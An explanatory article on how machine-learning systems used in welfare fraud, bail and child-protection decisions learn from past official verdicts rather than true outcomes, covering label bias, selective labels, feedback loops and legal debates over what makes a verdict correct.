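# AI in adjudication: training on past verdicts instead of the truth

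## What a model learns when past decisions are its answer key

Adjudication is the official settling of individual cases, such as whether a defendant waits for trial in jail, whether a taxpayer owes more, or whether a claimant qualifies for a benefit. Many public bodies now use machine learning in this work, often to score cases so that staff know which to examine first. Developers need many past cases with answers attached to build such a system, and those answers are usually the decisions officials made at the time. The system therefore learns to predict what the institution would decide or record, which can differ from what happened or from what the law entitled the person to.

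The Dutch city of Rotterdam is a well-documented case. Between 2017 and 2021 it used a model, built with help from the consultancy Accenture, to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. Officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people each year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its source code, along with the training data, which the city had disclosed by accident. The data described people the city had already investigated, each labeled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label covered unintended breaches as well as deliberate ones.

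### From the event to the database entry

A recipient in such a city might have a partner who starts sleeping at her flat most nights, and not report it, although Dutch law requires people on welfare to report changes in their living situation. Whether she has broken the rule depends on the facts (how many nights, who pays for what) and on what the rule counts as living together. The answer is the true state of her case, meaning the fact or entitlement that an adjudicator is supposed to establish. Nobody at the office can see it, and if nobody looks, any breach leaves no trace in the files.

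The office can learn about a recipient only if someone picks her case. Rotterdam selected cases through random draws, anonymous tips, "theme" checks on particular groups (such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood) and, once the model was running, its rankings. These routes bring in different people. About half of those in the training data had a fraud label, while random checks found some breach in only about 21 percent of recipients. People under 27 made up almost 7 percent of the city's recipients but 0.4 percent of the training data (52 people, where a representative set would have had about 880). Age nevertheless influenced the score more than any other feature. In a hypothetical example from Lighthouse Reports, tips uncover more fraud than theme checks do, and tips more often concern women. The model will then associate women with fraud, even if the whole difference comes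 from how men and women were selected for investigation.

The office then looks for evidence, and how much fraud it finds in a group depends partly on how hard it looks there. Some recipients have their bank statements and proof of address checked. Others get a home visit, where investigators reportedly sift through laundry and count toothbrushes, though a second toothbrush is weak evidence of a shared household. A light check can miss a real breach, while an intensive one gives officials more chances to find something, including small errors that a quick look at the paperwork would have missed.

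An official reaches a verdict, here meaning any official decision on a case, from a criminal conviction to the denial of a claim. The official may misread the evidence or stretch the rule. A claimant who cannot explain her bank statements may lose a case she should win.

Finally, someone enters the result in a database. The entry leaves out the official's doubts and doesn't distinguish a forgotten form from a planned deception. If the claimant later wins an appeal and nobody corrects the entry, the overturned finding stays in the training data. These problems can arise without carelessness. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that institutions collect most of their data for administrative purposes. An entry that is good enough for adjusting a payment may be a poor record of what somebody did.

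### What accuracy measures

Supervised learning is the standard way to turn such entries into predictions. Each past case has features, the recorded facts available for prediction, and a label, the answer attached to the case. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. Rotterdam's model used 315 features, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It consisted of 500 small decision trees, each trained to correct the mistakes of the trees before it. Developers usually then test a model on cases they held back from training and count how often its prediction matches the label.

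Throughout, "right" and "mistake" describe whether a prediction matches the label. If an investigator wrongly marked an honest claimant as a fraud, rating her as honest counts as a mistake and lowers the model's measured accuracy.

Real offices can seldom measure how much this matters because they lack a record of the truth, which a simulation can provide. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a food delivery company and gives AI systems the company's records, but not the simulator's hidden data on which couriers stole orders. When an AI system files a list of accounts to ban, the benchmark scores the list by the fraud losses it prevents, including losses from fraud that the company never detected, minus the revenue lost from wrongly banned customers. A real office that tests a model against its own findings would count an undetected thief as an honest courier,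 and the model's measured accuracy would rise if it made the same mistake.

Some offices address part of the problem. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) scores requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, a state benefit, for their risk of fraud. Its official record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in December 2025, gives the target as "historic Advances outcome data"; the barristers' magazine Counsel describes the training material as the department's data about past fraudulent claims. Staff review a mixture of high-risk requests and a random control group, without seeing the risk scores or being told that the model produced a referral. DWP reports that the model is around three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than random selection. The random group corrects for the distortion that comes from choosing whom to suspect, and hiding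 the score stops it from swaying the reviewer. But reviewers still decide what counts as fraud in both groups, so if they habitually mistake some kind of honest request for fraud, the model can score well by finding more of those requests.

### Verdict, later record, true state

Talk of "predicting fraud" or "predicting risk" tends to blur three possible targets.

| Target | Benefit office | Bail court | Child protection hotline |
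|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The office recorded fraud | The judge ordered detention | The call worker passed the report on for investigation |
| Later official record | The office recorded a new breach the following year | Police arrested the defendant again | The authorities placed the child outside the home |
| True state | The claimant broke the rules | The defendant would flee or offend if released | The child was in danger |

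*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses *Y\** for what decision-makers care about but cannot observe, and *Y* for the proxy label, the recorded label that takes its place. The paper divides model building into two steps. In the measurement step, developers decide how the recorded data will represent *Y\**. In the prediction step, they train a model on the result. They can check the prediction step against held-out cases, but they cannot check the measurement step this way because *Y\** appears nowhere in the data. A developer who simply picks the column headed "fraud" has taken the measurement step without noticing, and has assumed that *Y* and *Y\** are the same.

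The "Oracle Test", a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues recommend, exposes the assumption. It involves imagining a model that predicts the proxy with perfect accuracy and considering what concerns remain. In Rotterdam, such a model would predict exactly whom the city's investigators would mark as a fraud. It would still lump forgotten forms together with deceit and reproduce every wrong finding, so a better algorithm would fix neither problem.

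### Label bias, selective labels and label indeterminacy

Label bias is error that depends on who the person is or on other features of the case, so it does not cancel out over many cases as random clerical errors tend to. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses arrests as its example. Two people might have identical arrest records, though only one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If where people live has little effect on how much crime they commit, the person under heavy policing has probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there. That person is also more likely to be arrested again. In that case, a model that includes the neighbourhood will predict arrests better and crime worse. Its developers, who see only arrests, will count the change as an improvement.

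Selective labels are outcomes that analysts can see only for cases that an earlier decision let through. A court learns whether a defendant commits a new offence before trial, or at least whether the police arrest them for one, only if the judge released that defendant. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) express the problem in symbols in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Developers want *P(Y = 1 | X)*, the probability of the outcome given the features, but they estimate *P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1)*, the same probability among people for whom the earlier decision *D* revealed the outcome. Some people have no outcomes to learn from because they could not be released. In New Hampshire, for example, an arrest for murder can make a defendant ineligible for release.

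*Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on AI and judicial decisions, explains why the gap can't be filled by giving jailed defendants the reoffending rate of released defendants with the same recorded features. If judges also act on information outside the file, such as how someone behaved in court, then jailed and released defendants differ even where their files match. Testing has the same problem as training. D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision process that the system should improve.

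A missing label can sometimes be recovered. The benefit office, for example, could still investigate a claimant it passed over. Label indeterminacy arises when an intervention determines the outcome, so nobody can ever know what would have happened without it. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) introduced the term with a medical example: a comatose patient dies after doctors withdraw life support, and nobody can find out whether that patient would have woken up. Of the 2,676 cardiac arrest patients in the study's data, 1,650 were in that position. The researchers tried ten ways of supplying the missing answers, and the ten resulting models performed similarly on patients whose outcomes were known. But for 19.6 percent of the test patients with unknowable outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another put the chance above 10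 percent, and the results on known cases could not show which model to believe.

The follow-up work *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) therefore applies ordinary accuracy measures only to cases whose labels are certain. For the uncertain cases, it relies on experts' guesses, which are admittedly imperfect.

Lawsuits that end in a settlement have the same structure. Steging and Zbiegień (2025), in *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law*, point out that a developer who drops settled cases gets a skewed sample, because parties do not settle at random, while a developer who keeps them has to attach a court outcome that never existed. (Whether the law itself always contains one right answer is a separate and much older dispute.)

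The bail court's files can have all three faults at once. Police may arrest released defendants at different rates for the same conduct, the files contain no outcomes for detained defendants, and no further work could supply them. The faults also interact. For example, close supervision after release may make an arrest more likely for the same conduct. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (2023) allows for this by giving the proxy label a separate pair of error rates for each possible decision. Its basic model assumes those rates are the same for everyone who received the same decision. Uneven policing would violate that assumption, though the method can be combined with others that let the rates vary.

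Fraud is in one respect an easier subject than bail, because investigating a claimant today does not change whether they broke the rules last year. When a judge detains a defendant, no one can observe what the defendant would have done if released.

### Decision models and outcome models

A decision model predicts what the adjudicator decided, while an outcome model predicts a later recorded event. De-Arteaga and colleagues trained one of each on the same data from the child maltreatment hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which of more than 15,000 calls a year warrant investigation. The data covered 83,311 referrals about 47,305 children, each referral with over 800 variables. Using the first referral for each child, the decision model predicted whether the worker would send the case for investigation, and the outcome model predicted whether the authorities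 would place the child outside the home within 730 days.

Every call has a decision, so the decision model had no missing labels. The outcome model could learn only from calls that workers had sent on. It mostly agreed with workers about the calls they would almost certainly have screened out, giving them low risk estimates. This is reassuring, but no outcomes exist to confirm it. The researchers then built a partly artificial version of the data in which workers were right to screen out those calls. On that data, the outcome model's predictions for those calls were wrong, and copying the workers would have been correct.

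An outcome model also depends on official judgment, because the authorities decide whether to place a child in care and the police decide whether to make an arrest. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) makes this point about the tools American courts use to predict reoffending: people equally likely to reoffend may have different chances of rearrest, and those chances tend to be higher for racial minorities, especially for the drug and traffic offences that police actively look for.

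Verdicts also differ in kind, which further complicates decision models. A finding of fraud is a true or false claim about the past, whereas a detention order is a choice. *Man and machine* observes that judges often weigh more than the risk of reoffending when they make that choice. A model of detention orders will learn those other considerations along with whatever the judges knew about risk.

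Still, a verdict can reflect evidence that the database doesn't otherwise record, such as what an investigator saw when visiting the flat or what a judge heard from witnesses. De-Arteaga and colleagues rely on this when they propose accepting the human decision as the correct label wherever experts almost always agree, though they acknowledge that experts can also agree because they share a bias. Since either can be true of any file of past decisions, the question is when predicting verdicts helps a model find the truth and when it only reproduces the institution's existing beliefs more consistently.

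## When training on verdicts copies errors, hides them or removes them

How close a model of past verdicts comes to the truth depends mostly on two rates. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the institution labels positive, such as actual rule-breakers whom a benefit office marks as frauds. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the institution labels positive, such as honest claimants marked as frauds. A model can do quite well with imperfect labels if both rates are the same for every kind of case. If the rates differ between kinds of case, the model can be badly wrong and still pass every test against recorded verdicts.

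### From the true probability to the verdict rate

Take all the claimants who share the recorded features *x*. A proportion *p(x)* of them broke the rules, and the office catches a share *s(x)* of those, so correct findings of fraud make up *s(x)·p(x)* of the whole set. The other 1 − *p(x)* are honest, and the office wrongly marks a share *f(x)* of them. Adding the two gives the proportion with a fraud finding, *q(x)*:

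*q(x) = s(x)·p(x) + f(x)·(1 − p(x)) = f(x) + (s(x) − f(x))·p(x)*

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, derive the same expression for yes-or-no labels in general. A well-fitted model learns *q(x)* because its only training labels are verdicts.

Suppose that *s* is 0.80 and *f* is 0.05 for every case. A claimant who certainly obeyed the rules then gets a score of 5 percent, one who certainly broke them gets 80 percent, and everyone else falls on a straight line between the two. Because *s* is larger than *f*, the line slopes upward, and a higher true probability always means a higher score. The ranking is therefore correct, but the probabilities are not: a true 2 percent becomes 6.5 percent, and a true 90 percent becomes 72.5 percent. (If *s* and *f* were equal, everyone would get the same score and the verdicts would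 be useless for training.)

A correct ranking may be enough for an office to decide whom to check first, but distorted probabilities matter once it sets a cut-off. Suppose officials wrongly clear 10 percent of rule-breakers and wrongly mark 10 percent of honest claimants as rule-breakers, and the office wants to investigate anyone with at least a 10 percent chance of having broken the rules. It follows from a result of Menon and colleagues that the cut-off for the model's score should be 18 percent. A cut-off of 10 percent would select every claimant, because even one who is certain to be honest scores 10 percent.

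### Errors that average out

A model can also be more accurate than the verdicts it learned from. If officials get some kind of clear-cut case wrong one time in ten, at random, a model that gives all such cases the majority answer makes no mistakes on them. Menon and colleagues prove a broader version. With enough data and a flexible enough model, the most accurate yes-or-no classifier for the faulty verdicts is also the most accurate for the true answers, even if some kinds of case attract more errors than others. This holds provided that, within each kind, the institution errs equally often in both directions and less than half the time.

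They tested this on handwritten sixes and sevens, after removing the most ambiguous digits. When they flipped about 16 percent of the training labels, mostly on digits that were hard to tell apart, two different methods still classified more than 98 percent of new digits correctly. When they flipped about 45 percent, an ordinary method classified 69 percent correctly, and one suited to this kind of error classified 81 percent correctly. They also proved that the ranking stays the same when errors are most common in borderline cases, subject to a condition on how the two error rates differ.

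Some of this applies to adjudication. Officials plausibly make most of their mistakes on close cases, and a model trained on many judges' decisions can average out differences between lenient and harsh judges. But errors probably aren't equally common in both directions, because a criminal court that demands proof beyond reasonable doubt will acquit guilty people more readily than it convicts innocent ones. Averaging also doesn't correct a mistake that most officials share, because the majority answer is then wrong.

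### Equal conduct, unequal scores

Distortions are worst when error rates vary with the features. For example, two groups of 1,000 claimants might have the same true rate of rule-breaking, 20 percent. In group A, the office has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.05. It investigates group B more closely, perhaps with more home visits, so its sensitivity there is 0.90 and its false positive rate is 0.15.

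| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who broke the rules | 200 | 200 |
| Rule-breakers marked as fraud | 160 | 180 |
| Honest people marked as fraud | 40 | 120 |
| All findings of fraud | 200 | 300 |

A perfectly fitted model predicts a risk of 20 percent for group A and 30 percent for group B. The figure for group A matches the true rate only because the 40 rule-breakers the office missed cancel out the 40 honest people it marked as rule-breakers. In group B, 120 of the 300 findings are wrong.

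The ranking can now be wrong too. Someone in group A whose true probability of having broken the rules is 30 percent gets a score of 27.5 percent, while someone in group B whose true probability is 20 percent gets a score of 30 percent. An office that visits people with the highest scores first would visit the person in group B before the person in group A, who is more likely to have broken the rules.

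### Why more verdicts do not expose the mistake

Suppose that in another city the office never errs, and 20 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B broke the rules. Its files would show the same rates of fraud findings as the first city's. Models trained in the two cities would learn the same scores and do equally well on held-out cases. Ten times as many verdicts would only make the estimates of those two rates more precise. Anyone who knew *s* and *f* could solve the formula for *p(x)*, but estimating *s* and *f* requires cases whose true state someone has established independently, for example through audits.

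Some researchers fill the gap with an assumption. *Don't Throw It Away!* (Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of university admissions and assumes that true potential is equally distributed across social groups, so any difference in grades between groups counts as label bias. A similar assumption about the two groups of claimants would give the right diagnosis in the first city and the wrong one in the second. Even in the first city, it wouldn't show whether the office finds too little fraud in group A or too much in group B.

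A more cautious approach is to work out how much hidden error would change a conclusion. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, did this for COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the newsroom ProPublica reported that the tool wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and more often missed white defendants who went on to reoffend. ProPublica counted defendants as reoffending if they had a new offence on record. A common reply was that such gaps simply follow from the groups' different rearrest rates.

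Fogliato and colleagues asked what would follow if white defendants had reoffended as often as black defendants but been arrested less often for it. About 12 percent of the white defendants would then have reoffended without being arrested. The records cannot identify these hidden reoffenders or show how the tool scored them, so the rearrest data leave the true gaps between the groups uncertain. Under most of the possibilities, the gaps were larger than measured. The gap in missed reoffenders would be smaller than measured only if the tool had rated more than about 52 percent of the hidden reoffenders as high-risk, a larger share than among the white reoffenders the police caught. Fogliato and colleagues think this unlikely. Their calculation assumes that the arrest records of black defendants are exact and that there are no false arrests. They call these simplifications implausible but show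 how to relax them.

### When an extra feature makes the model worse

Developers usually give a model every feature they have, assuming that useless ones do no harm. This is reasonable if the labels differ from the truth only by independent random error. It can do harm when a feature influences how the institution applies the label, as neighbourhood does when police patrol some areas heavily.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn the neighbourhood example into a rule. Let *Y\** be offending, *Y* arrest, *Z* the neighbourhood and *X* the other features. Developers should leave *Z* out if, among people with the same *X*, it is on average correlated with *Y* in one direction and with *Y\** in the other, so that the average covariances Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*) and Cov(*Y\**, *Z* | *X*) have opposite signs. If the model's prediction is also linear in *Z*, leaving *Z* out reduces the average squared error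 in predicting *Y\**. Developers can calculate the first covariance from their records, but the second involves offending, which isn't recorded, so they have to judge its sign from what they believe about policing and crime.

A feature can also make predictions worse when both correlations have the same sign. Suppose that, among people with the same age and record, living in a heavily policed area raises the predicted risk by 10 percentage points, while the real difference in offending is 4 points. A model that uses the neighbourhood overstates the difference by 6 points, while a model that leaves it out understates the difference by 4. The equation behind the rule implies that the feature helps only when the real difference is more than half the predicted one.

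To try the rule on realistic data, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county. They trained one model on age and number of past arrests, and a second on those two features plus whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Both models predicted rearrest. Nobody knows who in the data really reoffended, so the researchers simulated it, using a formula in which a number *ρ* sets how far arrest in such a district raises or lowers the chance of a new offence:

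*logit P(offence) = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρ·Z*

The researchers scored each model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. The smaller model predicted offending better when *ρ* was negative, and the larger one did when *ρ* was sufficiently positive. Which model is better in that county therefore depends on the true value of *ρ*. The exercise can't settle this, because the researchers chose *ρ* themselves and the county's records don't include it.

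Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had a more direct measure of the truth in a second example, from health care. Hospitals had used predicted medical costs to choose patients for extra care, although sick people with poor access to doctors cost less. The researchers trained two models to predict costs, one with 150 features and one with the 128 that remained after removing past costs and demographics. They then checked which patients had at least three chronic diseases the following year. For every programme size they tried, selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more of these patients and more Black patients.

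### Five ways to miss the target

The formula describes errors in recording an outcome, which Guerdan and colleagues list as one of five sources of error in a model's target. The other four arise when the decision can affect the outcome or whether anyone observes it.

- Outcome measurement error is a systematic difference between the label and the true state.
- Intervention effects occur when the decision changes the outcome. A family that gets help after a report may avoid the crisis that would otherwise have followed, and its file then makes similar families look safe without help.
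- Selective labels are the familiar gap in the bail court's files, which hold no outcomes for detained defendants.
- Selection bias means that the people who received each decision differ from one another. If judges have rarely released members of some group, a model has few of them to learn from and may predict badly for the rest.
- Confounding occurs when something outside the records, such as behaviour in court, influenced both the decision and the outcome.

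Several of these problems can affect the same file, but research on how people work with predictive models has mostly left them out. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments and found that 66 assumed that the label was perfect, that the person and the model had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes.

### When bias in the decisions reverses

Rambachan and Roth (2020) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that selection and confounding together can make a model trained on prejudiced decisions prejudiced in the opposite direction. The common view, known as "bias in, bias out", is that the model will be prejudiced in the same direction as the decisions.

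In a hypothetical example, police decide which pedestrians to search for contraband. Officers see things that never reach the database, such as nervous behaviour, and search anyone who seems likely enough to be carrying contraband. Prejudiced officers require less suspicion to search African Americans. The data show whether a person had contraband only if officers searched that person.

In an invented example, a group of African American pedestrians look identical in the records. To an officer on the street, a third of them have a 10 percent chance of carrying contraband, a third have a 30 percent chance and a third have a 50 percent chance, so the true rate for the group is 30 percent. The officers use a lower threshold in each successive row of the table.

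| Officers search anyone with a chance of at least | Share searched | Contraband rate among those searched | Contraband rate if the unsearched count as clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 50% | 17% |
| 20% | 67% | 40% | 27% |
| 0% | 100% | 30% | 30% |

A model trained only on search results learns to predict the third column. As officers become more prejudiced against a group, they search more of its members who give little cause for suspicion. A smaller share of searches then finds contraband, so the model rates the group as less risky. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. A model trained to predict the search itself learns the second column, and one trained on all pedestrians, with unsearched people recorded as having no contraband, learns the fourth. Both rate the group as riskier as prejudice increases, which is known as "bias in, bias out".

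The fourth column is correct for this group once officers search everyone. The unfairness comes from the comparison with white pedestrians. Officers search them less, and the model counts any contraband that goes unfound as absent. In the formula, *f* is zero and *s* is higher for the group under suspicion. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) studies the same fault in medicine, where doctors test some groups less than others and records may treat untested patients as healthy. A benefit office creates this fault whenever it records claimants it never investigated as "no fraud".

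Bias reversal requires that the model learn from the outcome among selected cases and that officers have useful information the records lack. The officers' prejudice must consist of using a different threshold for selecting people of each race, and the outcome must be recorded fairly. If officers planted evidence, or ignored it on white suspects, ordinary label bias would return. Random misjudgments by officers need not undo the reversal, but removing race from the features can, unless the other features reveal it. Rambachan and Roth also caution that prejudice based on stereotypes, or on noisier judgments about one group, may work differently.

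They illustrated the result with New York's stop-and-frisk records for 2008 to 2013, which cover over 350,000 searches. They kept only stops that had led to a search, then erased some of the search results to imitate officers with different search thresholds for black and white pedestrians. They also hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the models. As the simulated prejudice grew, the model trained on search results placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half, while the other two models placed more there. This confirms that the mechanism works with realistic features, but it is weaker evidence about real policing because the researchers simulated the prejudice.

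The reversal also occurs when prejudice leads to fewer labels, as in hiring. A manager who sets a higher bar for black applicants hires only the strongest of them, so a model trained on the performance of those hired favours black applicants. By the same reasoning, if a judge releases only the safest members of a group, a model trained on later arrests would predict low risk for that group, while a model trained on the judge's own decisions would reproduce the harshness. In hiring, the predictions for black applicants also move further from the truth as the prejudice grows, so the reversal is not a sign of accuracy. Rambachan and Roth take no position on whether the resulting decisions would be fair.

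### How flags become the next round's labels

Once an office starts using a model, its scores affect which cases get labels next. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) calls this a model feedback loop, in which decisions change the data used to retrain or test the model. If cases enter the data regardless of the decision, there is no such loop.

Groups A and B from the earlier example show how a feedback loop can enlarge an error. Suppose the office can carry out 500 investigations a year. It divides them between the groups in proportion to the model's scores, picks people within each group at random, and records everyone else as "no fraud".

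1. The scores are 20 and 30 percent, so the office investigates 200 people in group A and 300 in group B.
2. With the same error rates as before, it records 40 frauds in group A and 90 in group B.
3. Developers retrain the model on that year's entries for all 2,000 people. The recorded rates are now 4 and 9 percent, so group B looks more than twice as risky.
4. The office investigates 154 people in group A and 346 in group B, and records about 31 and 104 frauds. Group B now looks more than three times as risky.

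By the fourth year, group B receives over 80 percent of the investigations, although the true rate is still 20 percent in both groups. Much of the damage comes from recording uninvestigated people as honest. If developers trained only on investigated cases, the scores would still be wrong, but they would stay at 20 and 30 percent.

The feedback loop can run away even if investigators make no mistakes. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police officer who visits one of two areas each day. The officer chooses the area by drawing a ball from an urn that holds a different colour for each, then puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour if the visit uncovers a crime. If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of visits depends on chance and the starting mix of balls, so it doesn't reflect the equal rates.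 If the rates are 10 and 11 percent, every visit eventually goes to the area with the higher rate.

Crimes that residents report themselves weaken the effect but don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding more of the incidents found in places that police visit often. If 90 percent of visits go to one of two areas, the system drops 90 percent of the incidents found there and 10 percent of those found in the other. In simulations based on estimated drug use in Oakland, this brought the split of visits close to the true crime rates. The proof assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the remedy might fail otherwise.

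Feedback enlarges whatever imbalance the data contain, and the group affected may not be the one people expect. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found feedback loops in a simulation of Baltimore, but over 300 simulated days the patrols concentrated mostly in White neighbourhoods, especially downtown.

Sometimes a flag becomes a label without any investigation. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022) describes this as common practice in fraud detection, where a company trains its next model on the cases its last model classified as fraud, treating them as confirmed frauds without ever learning whether they were. One system's decisions can also become another system's training labels. In a task set in Tomitsuka and colleagues' simulated delivery company, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to find thieves among 308 couriers. It built a model whose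 labels counted couriers as past thieves if the company's automatic risk engine had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft. The model reached an AUC of 0.932 on later cases, which measures its agreement with the decisions of the risk engine and staff. Astra called the labels proxies in its note, and the instructions had recommended using them. The evidence that separated thieves from unlucky couriers was elsewhere in the company's data.

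Training only on investigated cases avoids false entries of "no fraud", but a model can stay wrong about people nobody examines. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a very simple model, which can be applied to a lender. Ninety percent of applicants are one type and ten percent another, and all would repay. The model has one adjustable number, and any value above zero leads the lender to reject the larger type. The lender then sees only the smaller type repay, and retraining pushes the number to the highest value allowed, the farthest from the correct value of zero. A more flexible model might be less confident about the rejected applicants, but it would also have no repayments from them to learn from.

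Rateike and colleagues therefore favour partly random decision rules, which give everyone some chance of a favourable decision. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes an insurer's choice between detecting fraud and learning about it. Investigating only the highest-scoring claims relies on what the insurer already knows, while checking some of the others could reveal new types of fraud.

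## Legal arguments about what makes a verdict correct

Sensitivity and false positive rates make sense only if every case has a true answer that the verdict can match or miss. That is safe to assume for some questions adjudicators answer but doubtful for others. Legal philosophers have argued about the doubtful ones for more than a century, and their positions imply different training labels.

### Fact, rule and evaluation

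Who fired a shot is a question of historical fact. In *Unsafe Verdicts*, Risinger (2004) defines a fact as a claim that could, at least in theory, be disproved by observations open to most people. Either the defendant fired or someone else did, so a verdict on this question can be false even if the evidence is gone.

Deciding whether a claimant's income was below the limit means applying a fixed rule. Hart and McNaughton (1959), in *Evidence and Inference in the Law*, treat this as the simplest problem a tribunal faces, because everyone agrees on the rule and disputes only the facts. Once the official knows what the claimant earned, the rest is arithmetic. The official can still get the earnings wrong or misread the rule, perhaps by counting a loan as income, and a database entry of "denied" will not show which mistake the official made.

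Whether a police officer used reasonable force is a question of evaluation, and Risinger's thought experiment about negligence applies well to it. Suppose the jurors could watch a perfect hologram of an accident, smells included, and feel what each person felt at each instant. They would know every fact but would still have to decide whether the driver had been careful enough. Risinger holds that the law deliberately leaves that decision to the jury, which acts as a kind of legislature for a single case, and that such questions have no single right answer even in theory. A jury deciding market value may likewise choose any figure within a reasonable range.

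State of mind is harder to classify as fact. Only the person concerned can observe it directly, and everyone else has to rely on that person's word or imagine being in their position. Someone who holds a loaded gun behind another person's ear and pulls the trigger almost certainly meant to kill, but when a sober driver runs off the road at night, many accounts of what she was thinking are plausible. Findings of fraud often depend on intent, so they are less purely factual than they look.

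A single verdict can mix these questions. When the former basketball player Jayson Williams stood trial for manslaughter in 2004, nobody seriously disputed that he was holding the shotgun when it killed a man. The jury acquitted him of aggravated manslaughter and could not agree on simple manslaughter. A model trained on that acquittal would learn something about how juries assign blame, but not about who held the gun. Risinger was prepared to accept whatever the jury decided about Williams's responsibility, but regards even a shoplifting conviction based on mistaken identity as a serious injustice.

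Risinger also believes that in much, perhaps most, litigation the real dispute is over evaluative questions, because the parties tend to concede the plain facts. This is an impression rather than a count. If it is right, the most common verdicts in court files are the kind whose truth is least clear.

### Predicting a court and deciding a case

The best-known defence of predicting verdicts comes from *The Path of the Law* (1897), in which Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a Massachusetts judge, wrote that by the law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". He was describing the work of lawyers who advise clients. He asked his audience to look at the law as a "bad man" would, someone with no interest in ethics who wants to stay out of jail and keep his money. Holmes also discussed what machine learning now calls feature selection. A lawyer stating a case does not mention that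 the client wore a white hat when making a contract, because the court would act the same way whatever the client wore.

For a tool that gives this kind of advice, past verdicts are the right labels. A tenant deciding whether to fight an eviction needs to know how the local court treats tenants, even if it treats them unfairly. But the labels go out of date. Holmes thought that many decisions rest on a judgment of policy and "embody the preference of a given body in a given time and place". He tells of a preacher who, three centuries earlier, said in a sermon that a man had taken part in torturing a saint and later died in torment. The man was alive, heard the sermon and sued. He lost because the preacher had told the story innocently and so without "malice". By Holmes's day, a speaker could be liable for a damaging falsehood without any ill will. A finding of "no malice" would therefore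 mean different things in records from the two periods.

H. L. A. Hart, an Oxford legal philosopher, objected in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that prediction doesn't help the judge who has to decide, because a judge who asks what the law requires learns nothing from being told that it is whatever the judge is about to do. Judges treat rules as reasons for a decision and as grounds for criticising a bad one. Hart compared judges to the scorer in a game, whose ruling is final but who is trying to apply a scoring rule and may get it wrong. If the only rule were that the score is whatever the scorer announces, it would be a different game.

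Holmes and Hart conflict less than they seem to, because Holmes was writing for advisers and Hart was thinking of officials. The difference matters a great deal for training labels, since a system that helps an official decide should have learned the correct application of the rule, and a forecast of what officials usually do is at best indirect evidence of that. Judges can properly use forecasts in some cases. For example, American federal judges who must apply a state's law sometimes have to predict how that state's highest court would rule. Even then, they are predicting a court whose rulings on state law bind them, not their own next decision.

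Hart also accepted that rules don't settle every case. A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but may or may not cover a bicycle. A label can be right or wrong in the clear cases, but on Hart's account the judge has to choose in the unclear ones, and the label records that choice.

### Whether hard cases have a right answer

Ronald Dworkin denied that judges are free to choose when the rules seem to run out. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 case in which a young man had murdered his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. New York's statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong. Dworkin argued that principles like this are part of the law, and that a judge must look for the interpretation that best fits and justifies the legal record as a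 whole. On this view, even a hard case has a right answer, although competent judges may disagree about it. *From Postmodernism to Law and Truth* (Patterson, 2003) credits Dworkin with the argument that failing to prove the answer on one occasion does not show that none exists.

If Dworkin is right, even a label about reasonable force can be false. Past decisions are evidence of the right answer, but some are mistakes that later judges should not extend, and a developer would want to remove those from the training data. Finding them requires someone to work through the legal argument again, because no laboratory test can identify them, and that person may also be wrong.

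The disagreement between Dworkin and Risinger affects how to interpret a model's output. Suppose 60 of 100 judges would call a particular use of force reasonable. In Dworkin's view, either 40 or 60 of them are mistaken, and combining many judges' decisions might remove some of the error. In Risinger's view, perhaps none of them is mistaken. If so, a model that always returned the majority answer would correct no errors, and it would replace a judgment that the law leaves to each jury with one fixed policy. Collecting more verdicts cannot show whether Dworkin or Risinger is right.

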